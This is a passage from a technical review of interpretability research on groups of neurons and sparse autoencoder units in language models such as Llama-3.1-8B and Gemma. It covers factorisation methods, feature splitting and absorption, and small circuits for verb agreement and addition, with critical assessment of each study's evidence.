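Gurnee and colleagues chose compound words first and then looked for neurons that respond to them. An algorithm can instead start from the activations and find groups of neurons that nobody specified in advance. Researchers have also found groups one level higher, among the units of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Those units should already have separated the meanings of polysemantic neurons, so something else must explain why they form groups.

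### Factorising the activations of a layer

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, wrote the activations of one MLP layer as a matrix $A$, with a row for each of its $d$ neurons and a column for each of $n$ tokens. They approximated it by the product of two smaller matrices:

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Z \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times k}, \quad Y \in \mathbb{R}_{\ge 0}^{k\times n}$$

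Each of the $k$ columns of $Z$ is a candidate feature, which gives every neuron a weight. The entry $Y_{it}$ is the strength of feature $i$ on token $t$, so the layer's activations on that token are

$$a(t) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} Y_{it}\,z_i$$

The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) because $Y$ can't contain negative numbers but $Z$ can. $Y$ is restricted this way because a feature can be absent from a token but can't be present in a negative amount. $Z$ needs negative numbers because activations in gated models such as Llama can be negative.

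The algorithm starts from random matrices and alternately updates $Z$ and $Y$. At each step it keeps the largest 1 per cent of the weights in each column of $Z$ (5 per cent for GPT-2 Small) and sets the rest to zero. In a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves each feature with 143 of the 14,336 neurons. When a feature gets stronger or weaker, its contributions to these neurons change in fixed proportions, so each column describes a pattern of co-activation. Two neurons whose weights have opposite signs move in opposite directions.

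A neuron can have a weight in any number of columns. Suppose three neurons carry the features $z_1 = (1,1,0)$ and $z_2 = (0,1,1)$. The middle neuron belongs to both groups, and if both features are present at strength 1, the activations are $(1,2,1)$. Louvain and Leiden would assign the middle neuron to only one group. But the 1 per cent rule limits overlap, since the average neuron belongs to one feature when $k = 100$ and to four when $k = 400$.

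The factorisation returns groups for any data. If the number of columns, $k$, equalled the number of neurons, each neuron could have its own column and the reconstruction would be perfect. In the earlier example of four neurons that carry six features, four single-neuron columns reproduce every activation, so using the six pairs instead would not lower SNMF's reconstruction error. Neurons have to share columns only because $k$ is small, and they would still have to if their activations were shuffled. The groups therefore need further tests before they count as evidence about the model.

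### Steering with groups of neurons

For most of the tests, GPT-4o-mini wrote 200 sentences about 20 concepts. Shafran and colleagues factorised the activations on these sentences, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each feature from the tokens that activated it most strongly. They checked whether the features responded more to new sentences that fitted the label than to neutral ones. In most layers, more than three-quarters of them did, about as good as large public SAEs and better than small SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences.

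The causal test was steering, which means adding a feature to the model's activations while it writes. SNMF features translate directly into the residual stream, because each neuron $j$ has a fixed output vector $v_j$:

$$f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} z_{ji}\,v_j$$

The researchers gave the model the prompt "I think that", added $f_i$ or $-f_i$ at seven strengths, and generated eight continuations for each setting. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the feature's label and, separately, on its fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best setting. The comparison included both kinds of SAE and difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activations on 72 neutral sentences from the average on 72 sentences about a concept.

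SNMF scored higher than the SAEs in every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means. This comparison covers only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, as the paper used GPT-2 only in other experiments. The scores were modest. In Llama, the average SNMF feature scored 0.10 in the first layer and 0.45 in layer 23, the best of the five layers reported.

Part of the advantage may come from the choice of concepts. The SNMF features came from sentences written to illustrate 20 clear concepts, while the public SAE units were a random sample from dictionaries trained on general text. In later layers, the labels also came from the tokens that a feature's output vector directly promotes. A random group of neurons would also promote some tokens and get a label from them. Steering with random groups would show how high a score is possible without co-activation, but the paper does not report this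 control.

Steering also does not show whether the groups are necessary, because the researchers amplified them but did not ablate them on text where they are normally active. It does not show that the neurons depend on one another either, because their output vectors add up and each neuron could push the model towards the concept by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says this kind of factorisation is competitive with SAEs on small evaluations, but that large-scale comparisons are still limited. Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 features per layer, far fewer than the number of neurons.

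### A shared core for the days of the week

A smaller experiment on sentences about units of time gives the clearest evidence that the groups have a function. In GPT-2, seven SNMF features corresponded to the days of the week. Shafran and colleagues separated the core neurons, which all seven features share, from the neurons that belong to only one day. They then amplified each set in GPT-2 Large, again after "I think that", and measured the change in the logit of each day's name.

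| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Range of changes for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Amplifying the core raised all seven days, by 4.7 to 6.0. If the effects are additive, amplifying the core together with Wednesday's own neurons would raise "Wednesday" by 7.9 and every other day by at most 3.1. The core makes day names in general more likely, and the exclusive neurons determine which day. The separation isn't perfect. For example, Saturday's neurons also raise "Sunday", which fits the finding that the two weekend days share neurons that the other five lack.

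This overlap has a simple logic, but the overlapping features are related, so it doesn't explain why one neuron responds to both "prime factors" and "Schönhe". The weekday features overlapped little with randomly chosen features, but sparse groups rarely overlap much. In Llama, two random groups of 143 neurons would share 1.4 neurons on average. Sharing between unrelated features could easily go unnoticed in such small counts.

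To look for larger hierarchies, the researchers factorised $Z$ itself with progressively smaller values of $k$. Features for Saturday, Sunday and the word "weekend" merged into one, and features for single days merged into broader ones. In a wider test on 873 sentences, they compared the tokens that each broad "parent" feature promotes with those its "children" promote. The parents' top 50 tokens included 46 per cent of the children's top tokens in Llama and 37 per cent in Gemma. For randomly paired features, the figures were 5 per cent in Llama and zero in Gemma.

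Shafran and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is a property of the MLP layer, not an artefact of the factorisation. Their random baseline is too easy to beat to support that conclusion. The second factorisation approximates each child as a weighted sum of parents, so a child and its main parent will tend to have similar weights and promote similar tokens even if the layer has no hierarchy. A better baseline would factorise features whose weights had been shuffled among the neurons and compare the resulting parents with their children. The weekday experiment is more convincing because the core and exclusive neurons had different effects.

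### SAE units that occur together

At the coarsest level, SAE units group by type of document. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) identified which units were active in the same documents and found one large group for code and mathematics and another for English prose. The units in each group also tended to have similar directions. Two units can be in the same group simply because both respond to English, a case similar to that of the two French neurons in the discussion of measures.

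Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted coincidences on single tokens instead. They used SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B and measured the link between two units by their Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}}$$

They removed weak links until the largest connected group had no more than 200 units, which left most units with no links. Overall, some pairs of SAE units activated together more often than they would if they were independent, and many did so less often.

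One group in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has eight units. Seven of them each respond to one day of the week. The eighth is most active on "Tuesday", but it is also active alongside the other day units when the token has no space in front of it, as in "Monday" at the start of a line. Together with a day unit, it marks the missing space. Someone who examined it without the rest of the group would take it for a second Tuesday unit.

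In Gemma-2-2B, a group of units responds to the word "of" in expressions of quantity. One unit stands for "some of" and another for "all of", and when both are active the text tends to have "most of". The text is closer to "many of" when the "some of" unit is stronger, and closer to "almost all of" when the "all of" unit is stronger. Neither unit means "most of" on its own, although one could have guessed the combination from their separate meanings.

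Other groups seem to reflect ambiguity. In GPT-2 Small, separate units respond to "how" in questions and to "how" expressing degree, and several are active when the sentence could be read either way. Clarke and colleagues did not intervene on any of these groups, so they showed only that the combinations correlate with differences in the text. They also found that most units in a group could still be interpreted individually.

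### Modules for countries and their capitals

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) did intervene. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that combine a concept with a relation, such as China with "capital city". Each prompt started with three solved examples. For capitals, these were about Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, and the prompt about China ended with "The capital city of China is".

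An SAE with 16,384 units describes the residual stream after each layer. For every token in the prompt, the researchers selected the five most active units in each layer. They linked two units in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt had a Pearson correlation above 0.9. After removing units active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text, they treated each connected set of the remaining units as a candidate module. One prompt is enough to build this graph of linked units. The modules for a country were often nearly the same whether the prompt asked for its capital or its currency.

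Two units can easily have a high correlation over so few tokens. In the prompt about China, which has about 30 tokens, two units that are active only on the token "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, however strongly each one activates. The graph therefore tends to connect units because they respond to the same word in one sentence. Their correlation over a large body of text could be much lower.

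Before the interventions, Gemma gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 per cent. After the researchers ablated the China module, the most likely answers were the capitals of other countries: Madrid (39 per cent), Warsaw (10) and Rome (9.5). After they ablated the capital-city module instead, "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai" were all among the top four tokens, so the model still gave answers related to China but no longer reliably named its capital.

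Deng and colleagues also replaced one module with another. When they asked for the language of China, ablated the China module and amplified the Nigeria module, Gemma answered "English" with a probability of 71 per cent, and "Yoruba" was the next most likely answer. They repeated this for all combinations in three tasks, using questions worded differently from the prompts from which they had extracted the modules. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's answer matched the amplified modules.

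| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96 | 93 | 90 |
| Translation of 11 words | 75 | 98 | 64 |
| Changes to 8 verbs | 48 | 23 | 19 |

In the verb task, replacing only the relation never produced the intended answer for synonyms, antonyms or past tenses. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle such relations. Country modules were more specific than verb modules. Ablating country modules left verb accuracy at 100 per cent and translation accuracy at 93 per cent, whereas ablating verb modules reduced accuracy on all three tasks to between 63 and 73 per cent.

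The researchers used some judgement to select the modules. Two or three candidates per prompt usually had much larger effects than the rest. For the country task, the researchers chose among these by looking at how ablation changed the answers, and for the other tasks they combined several candidates. The steering tests used new wording, which guards against modules that fit only one prompt, but they kept the same countries, words and relations.

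For the country task, Deng and colleagues also steered with only the most influential unit for each concept and relation. This succeeded in 83 per cent of cases for concepts, 83 per cent for relations and 75 per cent for both. The difference from steering with more units is smallest for relations, where the success rate was 93 per cent (56 of 60) with more units and 83 per cent (50 of 60) with one. They infer that the model distributes each concept over a population of features.

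At least part of this difference has a simpler explanation. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so SAEs for adjacent layers will often detect the same feature. A China module that runs through most of the model may therefore be one feature detected many times. Ablating one unit removes the feature from one layer and can leave copies in others, while ablating the module removes them all. To separate the two explanations, one could compare ablating the full module with ablating a single China unit in every layer it covers. If both worked equally well, the module would be more a persistent feature than a group of features working together.

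In a small follow-up, Deng and colleagues repeated the translation task with transcoders, which approximate what each MLP layer computes, instead of SAEs, which describe what the residual stream contains. The success rate was about 27 per cent, which gives some reason for caution, though differences in quality between transcoders and SAEs could also explain the result.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

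If SAE units have separated the meanings of polysemantic neurons and still form groups, polysemanticity can't explain all grouping. The units for China and for capital cities have to be active together because answering the question requires both, and this would be true even if the model had a dedicated neuron for each. This argument assumes that the SAE's units match the model's features, but SAEs also split and merge features, which can create co-activation, hide it, or make units active together less often than expected by chance.

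In feature splitting, one unit in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower units in a larger SAE. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites a "San Francisco" unit in an SAE with one million units, which becomes two units in an SAE with four million and eleven in one with 34 million. When a feature splits cleanly, the narrower units do not activate together. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports separate units for tokens that start with "L" and tokens that start with "l", and no token can start with both. Splitting can also leave near-duplicates. The coffee study tested five coffee units from one SAE on words chosen to suit each unit, and all five responded to every word. A search for co-activation would report these five as a group, even if the model has only one coffee feature.

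In feature absorption, the unit for a specific feature also represents part of a general feature that always accompanies it, and the general feature's own unit stays inactive. In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a unit that responds to most tokens starting with "S" but not to "short". A separate unit for "short" was active instead, and its direction included part of the "starts with S" direction. When they ablated the "short" unit, the model lost much of its ability to identify the first letter. Ablation no longer had a significant effect when they first removed the "starts with S" part from the unit's direction.

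This happens because the SAE's training penalises activity. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing a short word that starts with S using a separate unit for each feature takes a total activation of 2. A single unit that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the word equally well with an activation of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so training favours the single unit.

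Absorption can reverse the apparent relation between two features. In a toy model, Chanin and colleagues made a general feature active on 25 per cent of inputs and a specific one active on 5 per cent, always together with the general one. The two features have a correlation of 0.40. After absorption, the SAE's unit for the general feature is active only on the 20 per cent of inputs where the specific unit is inactive, so the correlation between the units is −0.11. Researchers who looked only at the SAE would wrongly conclude that the features rarely occur together. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

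*HiPACE* (2026) studies a case where the SAE drops the specific features and keeps only what they have in common. If $k$ specific features are active and $\alpha$ is the size of what distinguishes each one, keeping them all costs $k$ active units, while using the common direction costs one unit and an error of $k\alpha^2$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active unit, the costs are equal when

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

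Above this value (0.375 for three features with $\alpha = 0.5$), the single unit is more efficient. Several co-active features then appear in the data as one unit instead of a group.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, traced a further problem with narrow SAEs, called hedging, to the reconstruction error. If an SAE has too few units to represent two correlated features separately, it mixes part of the missing feature into the unit for the other. A missing feature mixed into several units could activate all of them slightly whenever it occurs, making them look like a group. In tests on SAEs with 128 to 65,536 units, hedging fell sharply as width increased but occurred in all of them.

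Clarke and colleagues found that groups of co-occurring units became smaller and fewer in wider SAEs. They give the example of a small SAE that has to combine a "red" unit with a "circle" unit, while a larger one could have a single unit for "red circle". In that case, the combination might not reflect composition in the model. The same trend would also be expected if hedging caused some of the groups. But absorption gets worse as SAEs become wider, and it removes co-activation between features that really occur together. Fewer groups in a wide SAE can therefore mean either that the groups in narrower SAEs were artefacts or that the wider SAE misses real ones.

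Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) train general and specific units together in *Tree SAE* to reduce these errors. They report that their SAE recovers many more parent–child pairs than earlier designs.

### Groups of units for one feature

Even an SAE without these errors could need several units for one feature, because some features have more than one dimension. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe concepts such as temperature, colour and the days of the week as curves or surfaces in a model's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the activations from the average for "Wednesday" towards the average for "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly.

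Suppose the seven days of the week lie at equal distances around a circle in two dimensions. SAE activations can't be negative, so four units could represent the circle, one each for the positive and negative directions of both axes. Units for opposite directions would never be active together, while units for neighbouring directions would both be active for the days between them. One feature would thus produce both patterns, even if the SAE made no errors.

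Bhalla and colleagues find that real SAEs mix two ways of representing a curve. Either the same few units represent the whole curve and are active together, or different units cover different parts of it and tend not to be active together. A search for co-active units alone would miss the second kind of group, so the researchers fit an Ising model, which gives every pair of units a positive or negative coupling. In synthetic data, blocks of couplings matched the curves the researchers had put in. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) describes another method, which selects whole groups of directions during training, so that a group replaces the single unit.

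Shafran and colleagues argue that splitting in SAEs may reflect how a model builds specific features from shared neurons, and need not be a by-product of training the SAE. The weekday experiment supports this because it used no SAE and still found that the core neurons promoted every day of the week, while the exclusive neurons distinguished between days. SAEs also absorb general features into specific ones when the features form this kind of hierarchy. An SAE may therefore be more likely to hide a real group than to produce a false one, at least for the days of the week.

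Deng and colleagues' results are harder to attribute to the SAE alone, since replacing the China module changed the answers predictably. But the earlier tests on partly random SAEs showed that edits can succeed even when the units are largely arbitrary, so this success doesn't establish how many features a module contains. One could rebuild the modules from SAEs of several widths. If a module's effect stayed the same while its number of units changed, the number would mostly reflect the SAE.

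## Subject-verb agreement and addition in Llama: small circuits of single neurons

Researchers could avoid splitting, absorption and hedging by working with a model's own neurons. Few have done so when tracing how a model performs a task, because they expected each task to depend on too many neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), for example, used an SAE even for a one-layer transformer. Arora and colleagues tested this expectation in Llama-3.1-8B and found that about 200 neurons almost fully account for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. They attribute the earlier pessimism to researchers' choices about which numbers to treat as neurons and how to rank them.

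### Measuring a circuit for agreement

The benchmark, which Marks and colleagues published in 2025, pairs unfinished sentences that need different verb forms. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". In one of the harder templates, "The athlete that the managers like" requires "does", although the nearer noun is plural. For each of four templates, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

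The score $m$ is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, the researchers either mean-ablate everything outside it or mean-ablate the circuit itself, and compute

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average score of the intact model, $m(C)$ the score when everything except the circuit is ablated, $m(\bar C)$ the score when only the circuit is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ the score when every unit is ablated. Faithfulness corresponds to the circuit's sufficiency and completeness to its necessity. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the correct verb leads by 4 points in the intact model and by 0 with every unit ablated. If the circuit alone gives a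 lead of 3.6 and the model without it a lead of 0.2, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05.

Mean ablation makes this test easier because the averages preserve whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural. Neurons still gave the smallest circuits when the researchers used zero ablation in a version of the test without paired sentences.

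### Activations before and after the down-projection

Earlier studies had also compared neurons with SAE units, but they treated the entries of the MLP layer's output as neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the down-projection (the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$) turns 14,336 activations into 4,096 output entries, each a weighted sum of all the activations. Suppose a single neuron carries the relevant information and its output vector is spread evenly over the 4,096 entries. Keeping the neuron takes one unit, whereas keeping 90 per cent of the entries it writes to takes almost 3,700, each of which also contains contributions from other neurons.

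Arora and colleagues found that circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries, and the factor was roughly the same in Gemma-2-2B. They hypothesize that this is because activations form a privileged basis and output entries do not. The attribution scores fit this hypothesis. Activations have more extreme scores, so a few top units account for more of the total effect.

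### How RelP ranks neurons

The researchers can't test every possible circuit, so they give each neuron an attribution score and keep the top $k$. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other. It averages the gradient of $m$ over the steps and multiplies that average by the total change $\Delta v$. This took ten backward passes through the model, and the estimates can be noisy in deep networks. With these scores, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE units.

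RelP, which Arora and colleagues developed at the same time as another team, needs only one backward pass:

$$\text{Attr}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m_{\text{replacement}}}{\partial v}$$

The gradient comes from a replacement model that holds several quantities constant at their values for the current input, including the attention weights, the factor that rescales the residual stream, and the multiplier $\sigma(x)$ in Llama's activation function, $x\,\sigma(x)$. At $x = -1.28$, this function has a value of −0.28 but a slope of zero, so an ordinary gradient would give no credit to anything that acts through $x$. With $\sigma(x)$ fixed at 0.22, the slope is 0.22, and slope times input gives the full −0.28.

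A second rule halves the gradient wherever the gated layer multiplies two varying quantities. Without it, the total credit would double at every gated layer, because for a product $xy$, $x$ times its gradient plus $y$ times its gradient is $2xy$. The replacement model is used only for the ranking, and all ablations run on the original model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly the same as the number of SAE units needed. The number of distinct neurons may be lower, because a neuron that matters at two token positions is counted twice. For example, one neuron that responds to plural nouns in several languages is counted at both the noun and the preposition after it.

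The circuit is larger if one counts connections instead of neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80 per cent. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Arora and colleagues did not measure co-activation, and a search for it would probably miss much of this circuit. Some of the neurons represent whether the noun is singular or plural at the noun itself, while others promote a verb form several tokens later, so they contribute to the same prediction without being active on the same token.

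### The capital of the state containing Dallas

To study a task with an intermediate step, Arora and colleagues put 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" to the chat version of Llama. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had traced the same task in a different model in 2025, using transcoders that span several layers.

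RelP selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers picked 23 with informative automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name for every group except "state", which left the answer unchanged. For instance, suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

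Rescaling the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group had a similar effect. It could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", on a majority of the questions in the dataset.

These results show that the groups can influence the answer, but not that the 23 neurons are sufficient for it, since the other 234 kept working. The researchers also chose the neurons by their descriptions and picked a factor for each group. Some descriptions suggest that the neurons have wider roles. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

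### Twenty-eight neurons that add

The evidence on addition is stronger, because researchers tested whether the group was both necessary and sufficient. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B plain sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?" The model answers this question by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 into February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have counted around it.

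To show this, Feucht and colleagues located a small subspace of the residual stream that carries the answer to each type of question. When they copied its contents from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from "six months after August" into a sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. For these sums, the model gave the predicted number, ignoring any extra hundred, in over 60 per cent of cases, and it never answered with a month.

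The model represents a sum $n$ as a position on several circles at once, with coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right), \qquad T \in \{2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100\}$$

On the circle with period $T = 10$, each step is 36 degrees, so 14 and 4 are both at 144 degrees. The circle with period 20 puts them at 252 and 72 degrees. Together, the circles identify the number.

The two inputs come together in the MLP of layer 18. To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output vector $v_i$ lies in the answer subspace:

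$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R^\top v_i\rVert}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. For the 16-dimensional subspace used for addition, a random vector would score about 0.06, but 28 neurons scored above 0.4. Zero-ablating these 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Ablating the other 14,308 neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent, mostly because the model made errors on sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons are therefore necessary for most sums and nearly sufficient within their layer.

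Shilov and colleagues partly checked this result with a different method. They ranked neurons by attribution on arithmetic prompts, and the top 40 included between 60.7 and 93.3 per cent of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues found. The two teams share several members, so this is more a check on the method than an independent replication.

### Acting together without being active together

The 28 neurons fall into clusters, one for each period, and the neurons within a cluster respond to different remainders. Each contributes an arrow on the cluster's circle, and the arrows add up to one that points at the answer. Many neurons use the gated layer's multiplication to combine the inputs. In one neuron, the first factor responds when the hour is a multiple of five, and the second responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five, so the product is large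 only when both conditions hold.

Neurons that work this way don't have to co-activate. Suppose their activations follow exact cosine waves over the sums from 1 to 100, with every sum equally common. Two neurons with the same period have a correlation of 1 if they peak together, 0 if their peaks are a quarter of a cycle apart, and −1 if they are half a cycle apart. Neurons with different periods have a correlation of 0. A graph of positive correlations would divide the 28 neurons into many groups, even though they compute one sum together.

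The two neurons with period 2 come close to this extreme. One responds when the model adds an even and an odd number, and the other only when both numbers are even. They push the residual stream in opposite directions along nearly the same line. When Feucht and colleagues ablated both, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers, which have the opposite parity. The two neurons thus share a function but activate on different arithmetic problems. On ordinary text they might well co-activate, because both respond to numbers.

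### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) give a different account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describing arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". As Shilov and colleagues summarise it, sparse sets of neurons implement simple rules, such as detecting that one of the numbers lies in a certain range. The answer would then come from many rules that each favour some of the possible results.

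The two accounts overlap, since a neuron with period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 4 could count as a heuristic for the last digit or as an arrow on a circle. The circle account adds that the heuristics fit together geometrically, so several neurons can jointly indicate a remainder at which none of them peaks. Feucht and colleagues give evidence for this only in layer 18 of one model, and they did not study how later layers turn the sum into a month.

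Arora and colleagues found neurons in layers 19 to 31 that look more like separate heuristics. They traced 10,000 sums and looked for neurons whose attribution distinguished sums ending in one digit from the others. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a neuron scores higher on a random sum ending in that digit than on a random sum that doesn't. For every digit, at least one neuron had an AUROC above 0.9 or below 0.1. To check for false positives, they repeated the search for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9, and the AUROCs stayed near the chance level of 0.5.

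Some of these neurons contribute to two last digits. One has an AUROC of 0.91 for sums ending in 6 and 0.92 for sums ending in 7, close to the 0.94 that a neuron would score for both if it contributed equally to two last digits and not at all to the other eight. Such a neuron narrows the answer to two digits, and other neurons have to distinguish between them, as in the overlapping groups for compound words.

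### The claim that neurons are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, the company behind the addition study, made the much broader claim that researchers had misread the classic evidence for polysemantic neurons. He had led OpenAI's 2023 attempt to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. His essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", which the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, argues that what looked like an arbitrary mixture was mostly "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and gradually acquires related ones.

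IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* describes a language-model neuron that responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Cammarata also reinterprets a well-known image-model neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, arguing that it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. In support, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

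Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, in which he treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He also examined a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70 per cent had one main meaning.

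Neither percentage is directly comparable with OpenAI's 1.7 per cent from 2023, as thezvi notes of the 90 per cent. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail OpenAI's explained-variance test, because its other activations may be numerous or hard to predict. Sampling error in the new GPT-2 figure is only about 4 percentage points either way, so the result depends mostly on what counts as one meaning.

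A 2026 study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by Tigges and colleagues comes closer to the older standard. Shilov and colleagues cite it as evidence that the model's computation is sparse in its neurons and that short descriptions predict the neurons' strong activations. But in superposition, we would expect much of the mixing at weaker activations, as Elhage and colleagues found in their toy networks, and descriptions that work for strong activations don't rule this out.

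Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and some of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Recursive generalisation may explain how "iy" and "do it yourself" came to share the "diy" neuron, for example, but later layers still have to tell them apart. Nanda also objects that it is hard to be sure that an account of a neuron is complete, because the neuron may have further effects in combination with others.

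### Whether neurons in small circuits have other tasks

Neurons in a small circuit for one task can still be polysemantic. In the invented four-neuron example, each pair forms a perfect circuit for one feature, although every neuron is used for three. We would expect to find small circuits whether features are represented by overlapping groups or by dedicated neurons.

Comparing a few circuits can't settle the matter either. If Llama-3.1-8B performed 10,000 tasks, each with a circuit of 200 neurons chosen at random from its 458,752, the average neuron would belong to more than four circuits, but any two circuits would share only 0.09 neurons on average. The neurons that Arora and colleagues list for agreement (about 90), capitals (23) and last digits (40) are all different. Randomly chosen lists of these lengths would overlap only about once in 70 attempts, so the lack of overlap is almost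 no evidence of specialisation.

Some neurons do recur. Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons from their case studies because they appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. Shilov and colleagues also set aside "always on" neurons, and three of the four they name in one experiment are among those 12. Most predictions seem to depend on such neurons. Leaving them out makes a circuit easier to read, but also makes it look more specialised than it is.

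The addition study has the clearest evidence of overlap between tasks. Using the same threshold of 0.4, Feucht and colleagues found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one, an hours neuron, were among the 28 addition neurons. Their common function is to add, but they would seem polysemantic to someone who looked only at the topics, since they respond to August, Friday and one o'clock. This supports Cammarata's view that a neuron can look more mixed than it is.

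The results for the digit neurons are more mixed. One neuron that contributes to sums with a 6 in the tens place has an automated description about Lyndon B. Johnson, US president from 1963 to 1969. Another contributes to sums ending in 7, and its description mentions years such as 2017. In both cases a digit plausibly connects the two roles. But the neuron that best identifies sums ending in 1 has a description about the word "and" before lists. In the agreement circuit, one of the more influential neurons at the subject noun has a description about chemical production processes. Either these last two neurons have unrelated roles or their descriptions are wrong, and the attribution scores can't be used to tell which.

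Ablation across tasks could test whether these neurons are specialised. Researchers could remove the agreement circuit and measure the damage to questions about capitals, to sums and to ordinary text, compared with the damage from removing activity-matched neurons. They could also remove the 28 addition neurons and measure the damage on text that contains no numbers. If only the original task suffered, the neurons would be specialised in a sense that a circuit's small size or a short description of its neurons can't establish. Broader evidence on whether tasks share neurons has to come from comparing many tasks or from searches that start without a chosen task.

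## Neuron communities found across ten million prompts in Llama-3.1-8B

Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons without choosing a task beforehand. They ran ten million prompts through the model, recorded which neurons contributed most to each prediction, and grouped neurons that repeatedly contributed to the same predictions. They then ablated the groups on new prompts to find out what each group does. They found thousands of candidate communities, including one of six neurons that makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel.

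### Scoring each neuron's contribution

A prompt here is a piece of text that stops at some token, so that the model has to predict the next one. Half of the prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from web pages about mathematics. The researchers added about 500,000 more from narrower sources, such as program code and quiz questions. At the last token of each prompt, they gave neuron $i$ the score

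$$s_i = \left| a_i \cdot \frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial a_i} \right|$$

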